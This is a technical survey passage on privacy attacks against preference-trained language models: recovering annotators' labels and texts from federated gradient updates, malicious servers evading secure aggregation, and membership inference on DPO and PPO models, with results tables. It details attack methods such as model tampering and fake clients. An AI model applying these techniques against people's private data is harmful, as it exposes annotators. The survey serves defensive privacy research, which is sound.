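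A search of this kind can get stuck on a wrong answer. Pham and colleagues prove that the problem is convex, meaning it has no false minimum, if the server measures squared distance and the simulated update changes linearly with the guesses. The best guess is then unique exactly when no item's effect on the update is a combination of the other items' effects, which requires at least as many trained parameters as items. For a single gradient step with a squared-error loss, they give a formula for the solution. They add that even a unique best guess may be wrong, because the user may not have sent the update the server expects.

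The answer is unique under the same conditions as in the linear system for labels. Pham and colleagues warn that ranking models trained on pairs of items usually fail the linearity condition, because the training signal for a pair depends on the clicks on both items. Reward models avoid this problem because each pair has its own label, so the gradient of one step is linear in the labels.

A malicious server can also manipulate the items so that each one leaves a more distinctive trace in the update. It does this by altering the numerical descriptions that the device trains on. For pictures, it subtly changes the image, which has a similar effect on the features the device extracts.

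Pham and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen clicked item a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The recommendation experiments used MovieLens-100K (943 users and 1,682 movies) and Steam-200K (12,393 users and 5,155 games). Each device trained for 20 epochs with Adam, a close relative of AdamW. RAIFLE needed no manipulation here and reached an average AUC of 0.998 for movies and 0.960 for games. Its F1 scores were 0.983 for movies and 0.923 for games, compared with 0.593 and 0.671 for an earlier attack that doesn't use gradients. This was an easy case because the device sends back a separate list of numbers for every item, and the clicks can be read from those lists alone.

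Clicks on search results were harder to recover. Pham and colleagues simulated clicks on results from public search datasets and let each device take one training step per query. For a linear model on MQ2007, which describes each result with 46 features, the honest-but-curious attack had an AUC of 0.87 after 4 queries and 0.66 after 16. Manipulation raised these to 1.00 and 0.82. On MSLR-WEB10K, which has 136 features, the honest-but-curious attack had an AUC of only 0.54 even when there were about as many results as features, and manipulation raised it to 1.00. Having enough equations is therefore not sufficient. Many of the 136 features probably measure nearly the same thing, which would make the equations nearly dependent.

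The picture-voting experiment is the nearest thing to a test of a reward model head. A frozen vision model turned each picture into a list of features, and the device trained a linear model on them for five epochs using random up and down votes. These are the AUC scores for a server that knew the pictures but didn't alter them:

| Vision model | Features | As many pictures as features | Twice as many | Four times as many |
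|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.767 |
| RegNet | 784 | 0.999 | 0.918 | 0.772 |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 0.933 | 0.772 | 0.667 |
| MNasNet | 1,280 | 0.994 | 0.895 | 0.764 |

As the linear argument implies, recovery is nearly perfect for three of the four models when the number of pictures equals the number of features, and it declines when there are more pictures. Even with four times as many pictures as features, the attack does clearly better than guessing. Training a small neural network instead of a linear model gave the server more equations. With ResNet18 features and four times as many pictures as features, switching to a network with eight hidden units raised the AUC from 0.767 to 0.924. Manipulating the pictures made little difference for linear models but usually helped the attack on neural ones. Recovering a user's votes on 4,096 pictures takes about 20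 seconds on one graphics card.

Pham and colleagues then had each device add random noise to its update. They set the amount of noise with a privacy budget, epsilon, where a smaller epsilon means more noise. The search and picture results below include manipulation.

| Setting | Epsilon 1 | 20 | 100 | 500 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Games | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
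| Search, MQ2007 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Search, MSLR-WEB10K | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Pictures, ResNet18 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

Noise at an epsilon of 1 stopped the attack in every case, but it also reduced ranking quality. For a linear search model, a standard measure of that quality fell from 0.315 without noise to 0.298 at an epsilon of 100 and 0.228 at an epsilon of 1.

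### The missing experiment on reward models

As of December 2026, no published attack appears to recover labels from the updates of a federated Bradley-Terry reward model. Lu and colleagues tested their design only for leaks of membership and images. Jiang and colleagues tried to guess preference labels from finished DPO models, not from updates. Their attack compares how strongly the trained model distinguishes between the two responses with how strongly a model that never saw the labels does. *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, not preference comparisons.

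The evidence that labels can be recovered from batches is therefore a derivation combined with experiments on related systems. The attack should be easier on reward models than it was in RAIFLE in some respects, because a head with 2,048 features gives far more equations than a search model with 46, and a person who judges responses by hand is unlikely to produce thousands of labels in a round. Other features of reward models, including AdamW, dropout and training of deeper layers, should make it harder. Pham and colleagues note that their manipulation method doesn't yet extend to natural text, although a malicious server could still choose which texts to send.

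The largest unknown is how close the v vectors of real comparisons are to being linearly dependent. A researcher could measure this without a federated system by passing a public preference dataset through a frozen reward model and computing the smallest singular value for batches of different sizes. If real comparisons resemble the picture features, batches of several hundred would offer little protection, but if they resemble those of MSLR-WEB10K, a batch of about a hundred might protect most labels from an honest-but-curious server.

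### Secure aggregation

Wu and colleagues suggest secure aggregation as a remedy, which masks each client's update with random numbers. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on a list of random numbers, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masked updates look random to the server, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds all the updates, leaving the true sum.

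*Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) explains that this is also meant to prevent attribution, so that the server can't link anything it learns from the total to a particular person. For instance, the server might learn that somebody in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

The server can attribute labels to individual clients if it knows which client judged each pair. Suppose 100 clients each train on 10 comparisons that the server sent them, and no two clients get the same pair. Their total update is a sum over 1,000 comparisons, which gives the same linear system as one client's batch of 1,000. If the server can solve this system, it recovers every label and can look up which client received each pair. It doesn't need to break the cryptography, which hides individual updates but reveals their sum.

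If all 100 clients instead judge the same 10 pairs and take one gradient step, their v vectors are the same, so the sum shows only how many people chose a in each pair. A server could therefore help protect annotators by sending the same pairs to many of them. The count can still reveal individual choices when it is unanimous or the group is very small.

A server can also combine information from many rounds. It usually knows which clients took part in each round, and *Gradient Disaggregation* uses this kind of record to separate the totals into individual contributions. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) considers a passive server that separates only a few summary features of each client's update. This was more accurate for membership inference than separating whole updates, and the attack combines evidence from many rounds to infer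 a property of one client.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning?*, show why repeated observation helps even without secure aggregation. They attack recommender systems in which some parameters never leave the device, so one gradient doesn't provide enough equations to recover the data. Gradients from several training steps supply the rest. This worked with gradients up to 230 steps apart, although it became less effective as the model converged. For a head on frozen features, a second gradient from the same batch would only help to average out noise, but a client that draws a different selection of its comparisons each round supplies new equations.

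Secure aggregation doesn't hide the total from other clients either, since they receive the updated model. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports that a participating client can reconstruct sentences verbatim from other clients' training text using a single aggregated gradient.

All of these attackers follow the protocol, but a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending inconsistent models to different users. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that this attack works however many users take part, and would succeed even against a perfectly secure aggregation protocol. Pasquini and colleagues therefore blame the way developers combine secure aggregation with federated learning, which they say gives a "false sense of security".

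RAIFLE also isolates the target's update, but by manipulating items instead of models. The server arranges the items so that the target's update changes parts of the model that nobody else's update changes. Those parts of the total then contain only the target's update. In a search experiment with four queries, the attack had an AUC of 1.00 whether 10 or 1,000 people took part.

Adding noise on each device changes this, because the total then includes every participant's noise while the target's contribution stays the same size. At an epsilon of 500, which is weak protection for one person alone, the AUC fell from 0.75 with 10 participants to 0.60 with 100 and 0.54 with 1,000. Combining noise with secure aggregation therefore gives more protection for the same loss of accuracy, as long as the other participants are real.

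A malicious server may be able to fill a round with fake clients that send zeros and add no noise, so that the total contains only the target's update and the target's own noise. Preventing this requires a way to verify that the other clients are real, or a selection process the server doesn't control.

Clients can also compare short cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that they all received the same model, which blocks attacks that depend on sending inconsistent versions. The same check works for response pairs if everyone judges the same ones. It doesn't work when clients are supposed to receive different items, and it can't detect a change the server makes for everyone. Pham and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation in the updates and found visible differences in one search experiment but none in a picture experiment.

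A client that can't verify the other participants has to add enough noise to protect itself without their help.

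## Recovering the prompts and responses themselves

A server that doesn't have the text of a comparison can sometimes reconstruct it from the update. Researchers have recovered short texts almost word for word from the gradient of a full language model. They recover much less when the client trains only a small adapter or mixes many long texts into one update. This matters most in designs such as FedBis, where the prompt and both responses stay on the phone. A server that reconstructs them learns what the person asked and can then use the sign test to find out which response they chose.

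### Searching for a text that fits the gradient

The oldest method, gradient matching, dates from 2019. The attacker starts with random text, computes the gradient it would produce, measures how far this is from the client's gradient, and adjusts the text to reduce the distance. Text is harder to adjust than an image because words can't be changed by small amounts, as pixels can. The attacker therefore adjusts embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens (words or parts of words) inside a language model, and finally converts each one to the token with the nearest embedding.

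*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains that early attacks often found the right words in the wrong order, because a token's embedding depends more on its identity than on its position. LAMP, an attack from 2022, alternates between searching for the text and randomly reordering it, and uses a separate language model to favor natural-sounding results.

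Meerza and colleagues compared these attacks on the language model BERT, using short sentences from the grammar dataset CoLA. They report ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words the reconstruction shares with the original, and ROUGE-2, which does the same for pairs of neighboring words. Both run from 0 to 100. With one sentence in the batch, the 2019 attack scored 58.6 on ROUGE-1 and 7.6 on ROUGE-2, while LAMP scored 83.9 and 45.5. With eight sentences in the batch, LAMP's scores fell to 35.8 and 4.9.

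Some attacks took a shortcut by using the table that stores every token's embedding. Only the rows for tokens in the batch get a nonzero gradient, so the update reveals which tokens the client used. Clients can prevent this by freezing the table, which doesn't make the model less useful, according to Feng and colleagues.

Their own attack, GRAB, works with a frozen table and with dropout. It guesses which parts of the network dropout switched off and adjusts that guess together with its guess at the text. It then orders the recovered tokens one position at a time, keeping the four best arrangements at each step. Without knowing the labels or the exact sentence lengths, GRAB scored 80.7 and 53.4 on batches of two CoLA sentences and 53.8 and 30.9 on batches of 32. More dropout weakened the attack, but GRAB still recovered much of the text at a dropout rate that made the model useless.

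### Testing which tokens are in the gradient

DAGER, which Petrov and colleagues published in 2024, replaces most of this search with a test on individual tokens. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, set out how it works. An attention layer multiplies the embedding of every token by a matrix of weights. The gradient of those weights is

gradient = Zᵀ G,

where Z has one row per token in the batch, holding that token's embedding, and G records how the loss would change if the layer's output for each token changed. Multiplying the two makes every column of the gradient a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch.

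Suppose each embedding has three numbers and the client's text has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). One column of the gradient might be twice the first embedding minus the second, which is (2, −1, 1), and another might be their sum, (1, 1, 2). In every such mixture, the third number is the sum of the first two. The server can find this rule from the columns alone and then check every token in the vocabulary against it. Both of the client's tokens pass, and a token with the embedding (1, 1, 0) fails.

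The span of the columns is the set of all their mixtures. The test works if the batch has fewer tokens than each embedding has numbers and the rows of G are linearly independent. The span then contains the embedding of every token in the batch. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so an unused token's embedding is unlikely to lie in the span by chance.

This gives the server a set of tokens. It then works out their order using a deeper layer, where a token's representation also depends on other tokens in the text. In a decoder, the type of model behind most chatbots, it depends only on earlier ones, so the server can build up a text one token at a time and keep only the continuations that pass the test. In an encoder such as BERT, each token's representation depends on the whole text, so the server would have to test complete texts, whose number grows exponentially with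 length.

The limit on the number of tokens shows up in experiments. Meerza and colleagues ran DAGER on GPT-2, whose smallest version has embeddings of 768 numbers, using film reviews that mostly have 14 to 27 words. With 16 reviews, which have at most about 430 words in total, DAGER's ROUGE-1 was 92.2. It fell to 75.3 with 32 reviews, which can have more than 768 words, and to zero with 64 reviews, which have at least about 900.

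### Larger batches and longer texts

Three newer attacks use the span as a guide instead of a strict test. In Li and Li (2026), *SOMP*, the server ranks all tokens by how well they fit the gradient and keeps up to 3,200. It assembles these into candidate sentences, favoring those that fit the gradient and read fluently. It then computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the one the client sent, by repeatedly picking the best match and subtracting its contribution.

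FedSpy-LLM, the attack by Meerza and colleagues, returns to gradient matching but penalizes embeddings that leave the span. It then orders the recovered tokens by checking which token at each position produces a gradient most like the client's.

TIGER also adjusts embeddings, but only to bring them closer to the spans of the first 15 layers, without matching the full gradient. For each token of a decoder's text, it takes up to 3,000 steps from each of 500 random starting points. Kalikman and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia passages of up to 256 tokens. On the decoder Gemma-3-4B, TIGER did slightly better than DAGER when the gradient was exact. When they added random noise, DAGER recovered almost nothing, while TIGER's ROUGE-1 stayed above 70 up to a moderate noise level. On an encoder with 300 million parameters, TIGER scored 60 with as many as 16 passages in a batch.

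The table gives results for the other attacks. The texts differ in length and difficulty, so only rows with the same model and text are directly comparable.

| Attack | Model | What the client trains | Text | Batch size | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | BERT | Full model, embeddings frozen | CoLA sentences | 32 | 53.8 | 30.9 |
| DAGER | GPT-J-6B | Full model | Film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 8 | 69.3 | 39.2 |
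| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | Full model | Film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 8 | 88.4 | 73.5 |
| FedSpy-LLM | GPT-2 | Full model, embeddings frozen | Clinical notes | 16 | 77.0 | 70.4 |
| FedSpy-LLM | GPT-2 | Full model, embeddings frozen | Clinical notes | 128 | 20.2 | 7.6 |
| FedSpy-LLM | Llama-2-7B | Full model, embeddings frozen | CoLA sentences | 4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| FedSpy-LLM | Llama-2-7B | LoRA-type adapter | CoLA sentences | 4 | 55.7 | 36.3 |

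Li and Li report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128 film reviews. The attack also takes little compute. With GPT-2, reconstructing a batch of 16 long reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

Several passes of local training did little to stop SOMP, which scored 95.3 and 93.9 on short film reviews when clients trained GPT-2 for ten epochs before sending their weights. Doubling the number of epochs made no clear difference.

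Even a poor reconstruction can expose private information. In one batch of four film reviews, FedSpy-LLM's output was garbled but still included "hugh" and "Sandra bullock", the actors the review discussed. A medical question could leak in the same way, since a drug name and a diagnosis would reveal a lot even in the wrong order.

### Why adapters make text harder to recover

The last two rows of the table show how much an adapter can reduce recovery. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) explains why DAGER has trouble with LoRA. The thin matrix that reads the embeddings has only as many columns as the adapter's rank, typically between 1 and 64, so the gradient contains at most that many mixtures of embeddings. If the batch has more tokens than this, the mixtures span only part of the space the embeddings occupy, and the real tokens fail DAGER's test.

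Four CoLA sentences have about 20 to 36 words in total, so a high-rank adapter could satisfy the condition. A comparison with a 200-token prompt and two 300-token responses has 800 tokens, more than 12 times even a rank of 64. On the first step with a fresh adapter, the matrix that reads the embeddings gets no gradient, so the server has even less information.

A malicious server can get around the condition. In MineGrad, the server sends out a tampered base model and tampered adapter weights, which give each position in the text a strong, distinct marker and pass embeddings through the early layers almost unchanged. Each column of one adapter matrix then receives a gradient dominated by the token at a single position, so the server can read that token directly.

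From each layer, the server can recover at most as many tokens as the adapter's rank, but it can target different positions in different layers. With 11 usable layers and a rank of 16, it could recover up to 176 tokens. Sami and colleagues demonstrate the attack on text and images.

The tampering makes the model perform badly, which a careful client could detect. Sami and colleagues argue that people often download models without checking them and that phones train in the background, where nobody watches the loss. In FedBis, a damaged selector might also go unnoticed because it doesn't write the responses users read, so the chatbot would keep working normally.

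### The dispute over practical risk

The risk of gradient inversion has already affected decisions about real systems. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that such attacks might recover patient data from the model weights, and the project did not continue.

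Valadi and colleagues think the danger is often overstated. They studied image classification and object detection with an honest-but-curious server and found reconstruction improbable for modern, well-optimized models, even with one image per batch. *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Its attack, FedLeak, reconstructs data in detail under settings taken from published studies and industry software. The examples analyzed in that paper are also images.

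The threat model doesn't explain the disagreement. In both papers, the server follows the protocol and has no generative model trained on data like the client's. Valadi and colleagues even give the attacker the correct labels and switch off dropout.

The papers differ more in the networks they study and the questions they address. Fan, Wang and colleagues argue that the gradient almost always determines the image, and that earlier attacks failed because their search stopped too soon. In a network with three hidden layers, an earlier attack stopped when the gradient of its reconstructed image was still 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true gradient. Even visibly disturbed copies of the true image had gradients less than 0.1 away on average. The researchers' proof that only one image fits the gradient covers fully connected networks, and they say it extends to other kinds only to some extent.

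Valadi and colleagues test whether a search could find the image by moving step by step from an uninformed starting image toward the true one and checking whether the attack's measure of fit improves more in this direction than in random ones. Networks more like those in real products were more resistant. All three object detectors they tested resisted the attack under ordinary training, but the small YOLOv8-nano became vulnerable when clients ran it in prediction mode, which changes how the network normalizes its inputs.

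These findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because a gradient can determine an image even when no practical search will find it. The search is easier when the network is small and simple, while a large modern network can leave the attacker with no useful signal for improving a guess.

Neither paper settles the question for text. Valadi and colleagues study only gradient-matching attacks and say it remains open whether their results carry over to other kinds of data. DAGER instead uses an exact relationship within a layer and picks tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the failure of gradient matching on images is weak evidence against it. A better reason to doubt that a passive server could read people's prompts is that adapters and long texts break the conditions the span test requires.

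### What carries over to comparisons

The text experiments above use classification or next-word prediction, so we have to infer from how the attacks operate how well they would work on comparisons.

FedBis most resembles the setups researchers have tested, because its selector is a classifier that reads the prompt and both responses as one text. The server also knows the instructions that come before every comparison, so it can start its reconstruction from correct text. But recovery is harder because clients train an adapter and the texts are much longer than CoLA sentences. An honest-but-curious server would probably recover fragments at best. A malicious server that supplies the base model could try an attack like MineGrad.

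A reward model processes a comparison as two texts, the prompt followed by each response. The two responses enter the gradient with opposite signs. This doesn't affect the span test, because an embedding and its negative lie on the same line. Tokens from the preferred and rejected responses therefore pass equally well, and the server can recover the text without knowing the label.

In a decoder, the tokens of the shared prompt have the same representations in both texts, because nothing before them differs. The two texts' contributions to the gradient through these tokens have opposite signs and may partly cancel. They would cancel completely only if both responses depended on the prompt in exactly the same way. The prompt could therefore leave a fainter trace than the responses, and rounding or noise might hide it first. Even then, someone who recovered both responses could often infer the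 prompt from them.

A shared prompt could also cause errors in attacks designed for unrelated texts. Li and Li found that DAGER often merges texts with similar beginnings. When TIGER reconstructs several texts, it favors different first tokens, but two responses to one prompt both follow the same opening text. An attacker who knew the data were comparisons could fix both problems by reconstructing the prompt once and then looking for two continuations.

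The last stage of SOMP would suit comparisons well. If the server has a list of candidate responses, it can compute the gradient of each one's score. The client's gradient is a weighted sum of these gradients, with negative weights for preferred responses and positive weights for rejected ones. SOMP already allows weights of either sign, so it could recover the text and the label together. The two weights in a comparison are also equal in size, which would help the server match each preferred response to the rejected one it was compared with.

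Long texts quickly exceed the number of tokens the span test can handle. In a model whose embeddings have 2,048 numbers, the test could handle two comparisons of 800 tokens each, but not three. If the server already had the text, the same 2,048 numbers could be enough to recover the labels of a thousand comparisons.

Secure aggregation should therefore protect text much better than it protects labels. Feng and colleagues point out that summing several clients' gradients is equivalent to training on one larger batch. If 100 clients each contributed 10 comparisons of this length, the summed gradient would combine 800,000 tokens, far more than in any of these experiments. A server that had sent out the pairs itself could still solve for the labels.

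Attackers also need to know whether a reconstruction is right. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most attacks can't certify their own results, although a person can judge whether recovered text is plausible. But Li and Li found that DAGER can mix up two texts and still produce fluent output, so plausibility is an unreliable guide. A stronger check would be to compute the gradient of the reconstructed comparison under each possible label and see whether either matches the client's gradient.

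An update from the scoring head alone gives the server much less information. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, show that each row of a layer's gradient is one mixture of that layer's inputs, and that their method needs at least one usable row per example in the batch. The gradient of a head that produces a single score has only one row, and for one comparison that row is a multiple of the feature difference v. Whatever the responses have in common, probably including much of their topic, cancels out of v, so a server without a list of candidate texts would have little chance of reconstructing the responses.

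## What the finished model still reveals about its training comparisons

Someone who downloads a finished model sees only the final weights, which are the product of thousands of training steps. If the developer used DPO, those weights can still be used to tell whether a given comparison was in the training data and to improve a guess at its label. Both inferences are much less reliable than they would be from a single update. When the developer instead trains a reward model, uses it for reinforcement learning and releases only the language model, researchers have found almost no trace of the comparisons in the released weights.

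### Detecting whether a comparison was in the training data

DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and usually does so more strongly for comparisons it trained on than for new ones. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, use this difference in a membership attack called PREMIA. For each response y to a prompt x, the attacker computes

ρ(y) = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x),

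where π is the released model and π_ref is a reference model, ideally the same model before preference training. The score for the whole comparison is ρ(preferred) − ρ(rejected), and a high score suggests that the comparison was in the training data.

Suppose training tripled the probability of one comparison's preferred response and halved that of its rejected response. The score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. For a new comparison, the two probabilities might change by factors of 1.5 and 0.9, giving a score of 0.6. A threshold between the two scores would separate the training comparison from the new one.

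The attacker needs the text, the label and exact probabilities from both models. This is realistic when a developer fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result. Feng, Kasa and colleagues call their assumptions optimistic and treat the attack's success as a practical upper bound on the risk.

The experiments used models from the GPT-2, Gemma, OpenLlama and Mistral families and two datasets. In the Stack Exchange data, the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more votes. In the IMDB data, the preferred film review is the more positive one. The table gives the AUC for telling training comparisons from others, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the language model using a reward model's scores.

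| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLlama-7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, the attack worked well against every DPO model but barely beat guessing against PPO. The DPO results probably aren't explained by a difference between the training and outside questions, because the attack had an AUC of only 0.55 against a Mistral model with supervised fine-tuning but no DPO.

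The attack worked better with both responses than with one. For Mistral-7B, the AUC was 0.80 with only the preferred response and 0.76 with only the rejected one. Older membership tests, which ignore the structure of preference data, reached only 0.54 to 0.60 on the preferred response. The attacker doesn't need the exact starting model. When Feng, Kasa and colleagues used an OpenLlama model of a different size as the reference, the AUC for whole comparisons was still 0.86 to 0.88.

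The attack was much weaker on IMDB, where one simple rule determines the labels. Mistral-7B could pick the preferred review over 90% of the time after training on a fifth of the data. A model that has learned the rule behaves similarly on new comparisons and those it trained on, which makes them hard to tell apart. Votes on technical answers are harder to predict, so the model is more likely to fit individual comparisons.

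In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) adapted PREMIA to Gemma 2 2B, using logarithms and correcting for response length. They ran 100 steps of DPO on a pool of 1,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a comparison as a member if training had drawn it at least once, and took the non-members from the same pool, so the two groups should have been similar. The average AUC over three runs was 0.804, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.790. Guessing would give about 0.5 on either measure here.

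Adding synthetic comparisons, in which the preferred response withholds a private identifier and the rejected one reveals it, lowered the overall AUC to between 0.596 and 0.629 and the second measure to between 0.541 and 0.575. However, the drop is a poor guide to how well the original annotators were protected. With the largest number of added comparisons, the AUC was 0.806 for helpfulness and 0.813 for harmlessness, compared with 0.815 and 0.795 with none. The attack did little better than guessing on the synthetic comparisons, which probably pulled down the overall AUC. The groups were small, some with as few as 17 members, so the smaller differences mean little.

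A high score is also weaker evidence that an exact record was in the training data than these AUCs suggest. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) cites earlier findings that a record outside the training data often looks like a member if it closely resembles one that was included. Preference datasets often contain several comparisons of responses to the same prompt. An attacker might therefore identify the right conversation but the wrong comparison.

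### Why reinforcement learning leaves less behind

DPO computes its loss on the responses in the dataset, so each step directly changes how likely the model is to produce them. PPO needs only prompts, to which the language model writes new responses. The reward model scores these responses, so a preference label can affect the language model only through the scores. Feng, Kasa and colleagues prove, under strong simplifying assumptions, that membership in the training data is at least as easy to infer from a DPO model as from a PPO model.

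PPO's extra privacy did not obviously make the model worse in the experiment. On Stack Exchange, the PPO version of Mistral-7B had an average reward of −0.77, compared with −1.04 for the DPO version. Average reward may favor PPO, which trains directly for high reward scores, but the two versions were close on most measures of text quality.

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, which tested whether models reproduce training text. They counted an example as memorized if the model completed it almost word for word and a control model that hadn't seen it did not. The model memorized 17.6% of one set of examples when it was fine-tuned on them directly, but 0.9% when the examples' code reached it only through a reward model. With IPO, a relative of DPO, the figure was 18.2% for a 2-billion-parameter model and 19.5%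 for a 7-billion-parameter one.

*From Representation to Readout* (2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on mathematics problems, which compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. Fine-tuning on the written solutions lowered the model's loss on them by 0.16 more than on solutions it hadn't seen. Under reinforcement learning, the difference was below 0.01. The reward didn't use the written solutions, so training didn't directly push the model to make them more likely.

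Reinforcement learning doesn't protect all the training text from extraction, though. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that released models readily reproduce data from later training stages, including reinforcement learning. Pappu and colleagues also found that text memorized during an earlier round of fine-tuning often survived reinforcement learning. A company that fine-tunes on the preferred responses before using PPO could therefore expose those responses through the fine-tuning, even if the reward model adds almost nothing to the exposure.

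### Guessing the label from the final weights

PREMIA assumes that the attacker already knows which response the annotator preferred. Jiang and colleagues test an attacker who has the prompt and both responses but not the label. The attacker computes

log π(y | x) − log π_base(y | x)

for each response, where π_base is the original pretrained model, and guesses that the annotator preferred the response with the higher value. This is close to PREMIA's score. Roughly speaking, the sign of the difference between the two responses gives a guess at the label, and its size is evidence of membership.

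The share of correct guesses overstates the leak, because the text alone often gives the label away and a model that has learned people's general tastes also guesses well on comparisons it never saw. To correct for both, Jiang and colleagues calculate a memorization advantage:

One measure of what the finished model reveals about its training comparisons is its gain in accuracy over the prior model on those comparisons, minus its gain over the prior model on unseen comparisons.

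The prior model is the pretrained model, which hasn't seen the labels. It guesses that the annotator preferred whichever response it considers more likely. These made-up accuracies show how the calculation works:

| | Training comparisons | Unseen comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 75% | 65% |
| Prior model | 56% | 55% |
| Gain from training | 19 points | 10 points |

The memorization advantage is 9 percentage points. Out of 100 training comparisons, the attacker guesses 75 labels correctly, 19 more than the prior model would have got without any preference data. Learning people's general tastes accounts for about 10 of those 19, and the remaining 9 count as memorization.

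The formula can be rearranged to compare each model's accuracy on the two sets. The trained model is 10 points more accurate on training comparisons than on unseen ones, and the prior model is 1 point more accurate, so the advantage is again 9 points. Subtracting the prior model's difference corrects for one set being easier than the other. The prior model doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its accuracy is about the same on both sets.

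Jiang and colleagues ran the test on Anthropic-HH (conversations with a chatbot), TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) and UltraFeedback (instructions for a chatbot). The table gives the memorization advantage in percentage points. The private methods add randomness to the labels or to their effect on the loss, and a smaller epsilon means more randomness.

| Training method | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR | UltraFeedback |
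|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.76 | 7.36 | 9.58 |
| DPO on randomly flipped labels, epsilon 1 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| DPO on randomly flipped labels, epsilon 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| PrivDPO (their own method), epsilon 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Ordinary DPO gave the attacker a clear advantage even though training used each comparison only once. Across the 161,000 comparisons in Anthropic-HH, an advantage of 9.76 points would mean almost 16,000 additional correct guesses. The attacker wouldn't know which guesses those were, so the average is a poor measure of how confident they could be about any one person.

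Some of this advantage may come from the supervised warm-up before DPO. In the paper's main experiments, only the private methods replace the standard warm-up with the version that doesn't use the label. The attack measures all changes from the pretrained model, including those from the warm-up. If the same setup applied here, the table compares two complete training procedures, not just two versions of DPO.

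Jiang and colleagues describe their attack as a "lower-bound sanity check" and not the worst case. A stronger attacker could train many similar models, some with a given comparison and some without it, to learn how its label affects the scores. A result near zero means this simple attack failed, but a stronger one might still succeed.

### Why a single update reveals more

A server that has the exact gradient of one known comparison can determine its label with certainty. The final weights improve the accuracy of a guess by only about 10 percentage points, largely because they combine the effects of so many comparisons. With the batch size of 64 that Jiang and colleagues used, one pass through Anthropic-HH takes about 2,500 steps. If training changed only a scoring head with 2,048 weights, the attacker would have 2,048 equations for 161,000 unknown labels, or about 79 labels per equation.

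Most developers train more than the head, and a full language model has far more parameters than the dataset has comparisons, so the number of equations doesn't rule out recovery. But the preference axis of each comparison depends on the weights at the time the model trained on it, and the attacker has only the final weights. To set up the equations, the attacker would have to reproduce the whole run, including the order of the comparisons and the state of the optimizer. They could guess a set of labels and simulate the run, but each guess would take as much compute as training the model.

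One label also has little effect on the model's overall behavior. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on Anthropic's data with some labels deliberately swapped. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, and a model with 2 billion required 33%. An attacker therefore can't detect one label from the model's average performance and has to look at how the model scores that particular comparison, where the effect is likely to be largest.

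An attacker can sometimes still recover labels from the finished model when the dataset is small. If a developer trains only a scoring head on frozen features, using plain gradient descent and fewer comparisons than features, an attacker who has the texts and the starting weights can often solve for every label, just as a server can after many local steps. The dataset for a reward model fitted to one person's choices could easily be this small.

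Intermediate checkpoints fall between these cases. If a developer uses a batch size of 64 and publishes a checkpoint every 100 steps, the change between neighboring checkpoints reflects at most 6,400 comparisons. Jiang and colleagues include an attacker with access to intermediate checkpoints in their threat model, but the attack they ran uses only the trained model.

Patterns shared by many records survive averaging much better than individual labels do. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who use a fine-tuned model's answers to estimate facts about a whole dataset, such as the share of female patients. Such an estimate doesn't reveal any one patient's record.

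### Released reward models and unusual judgments

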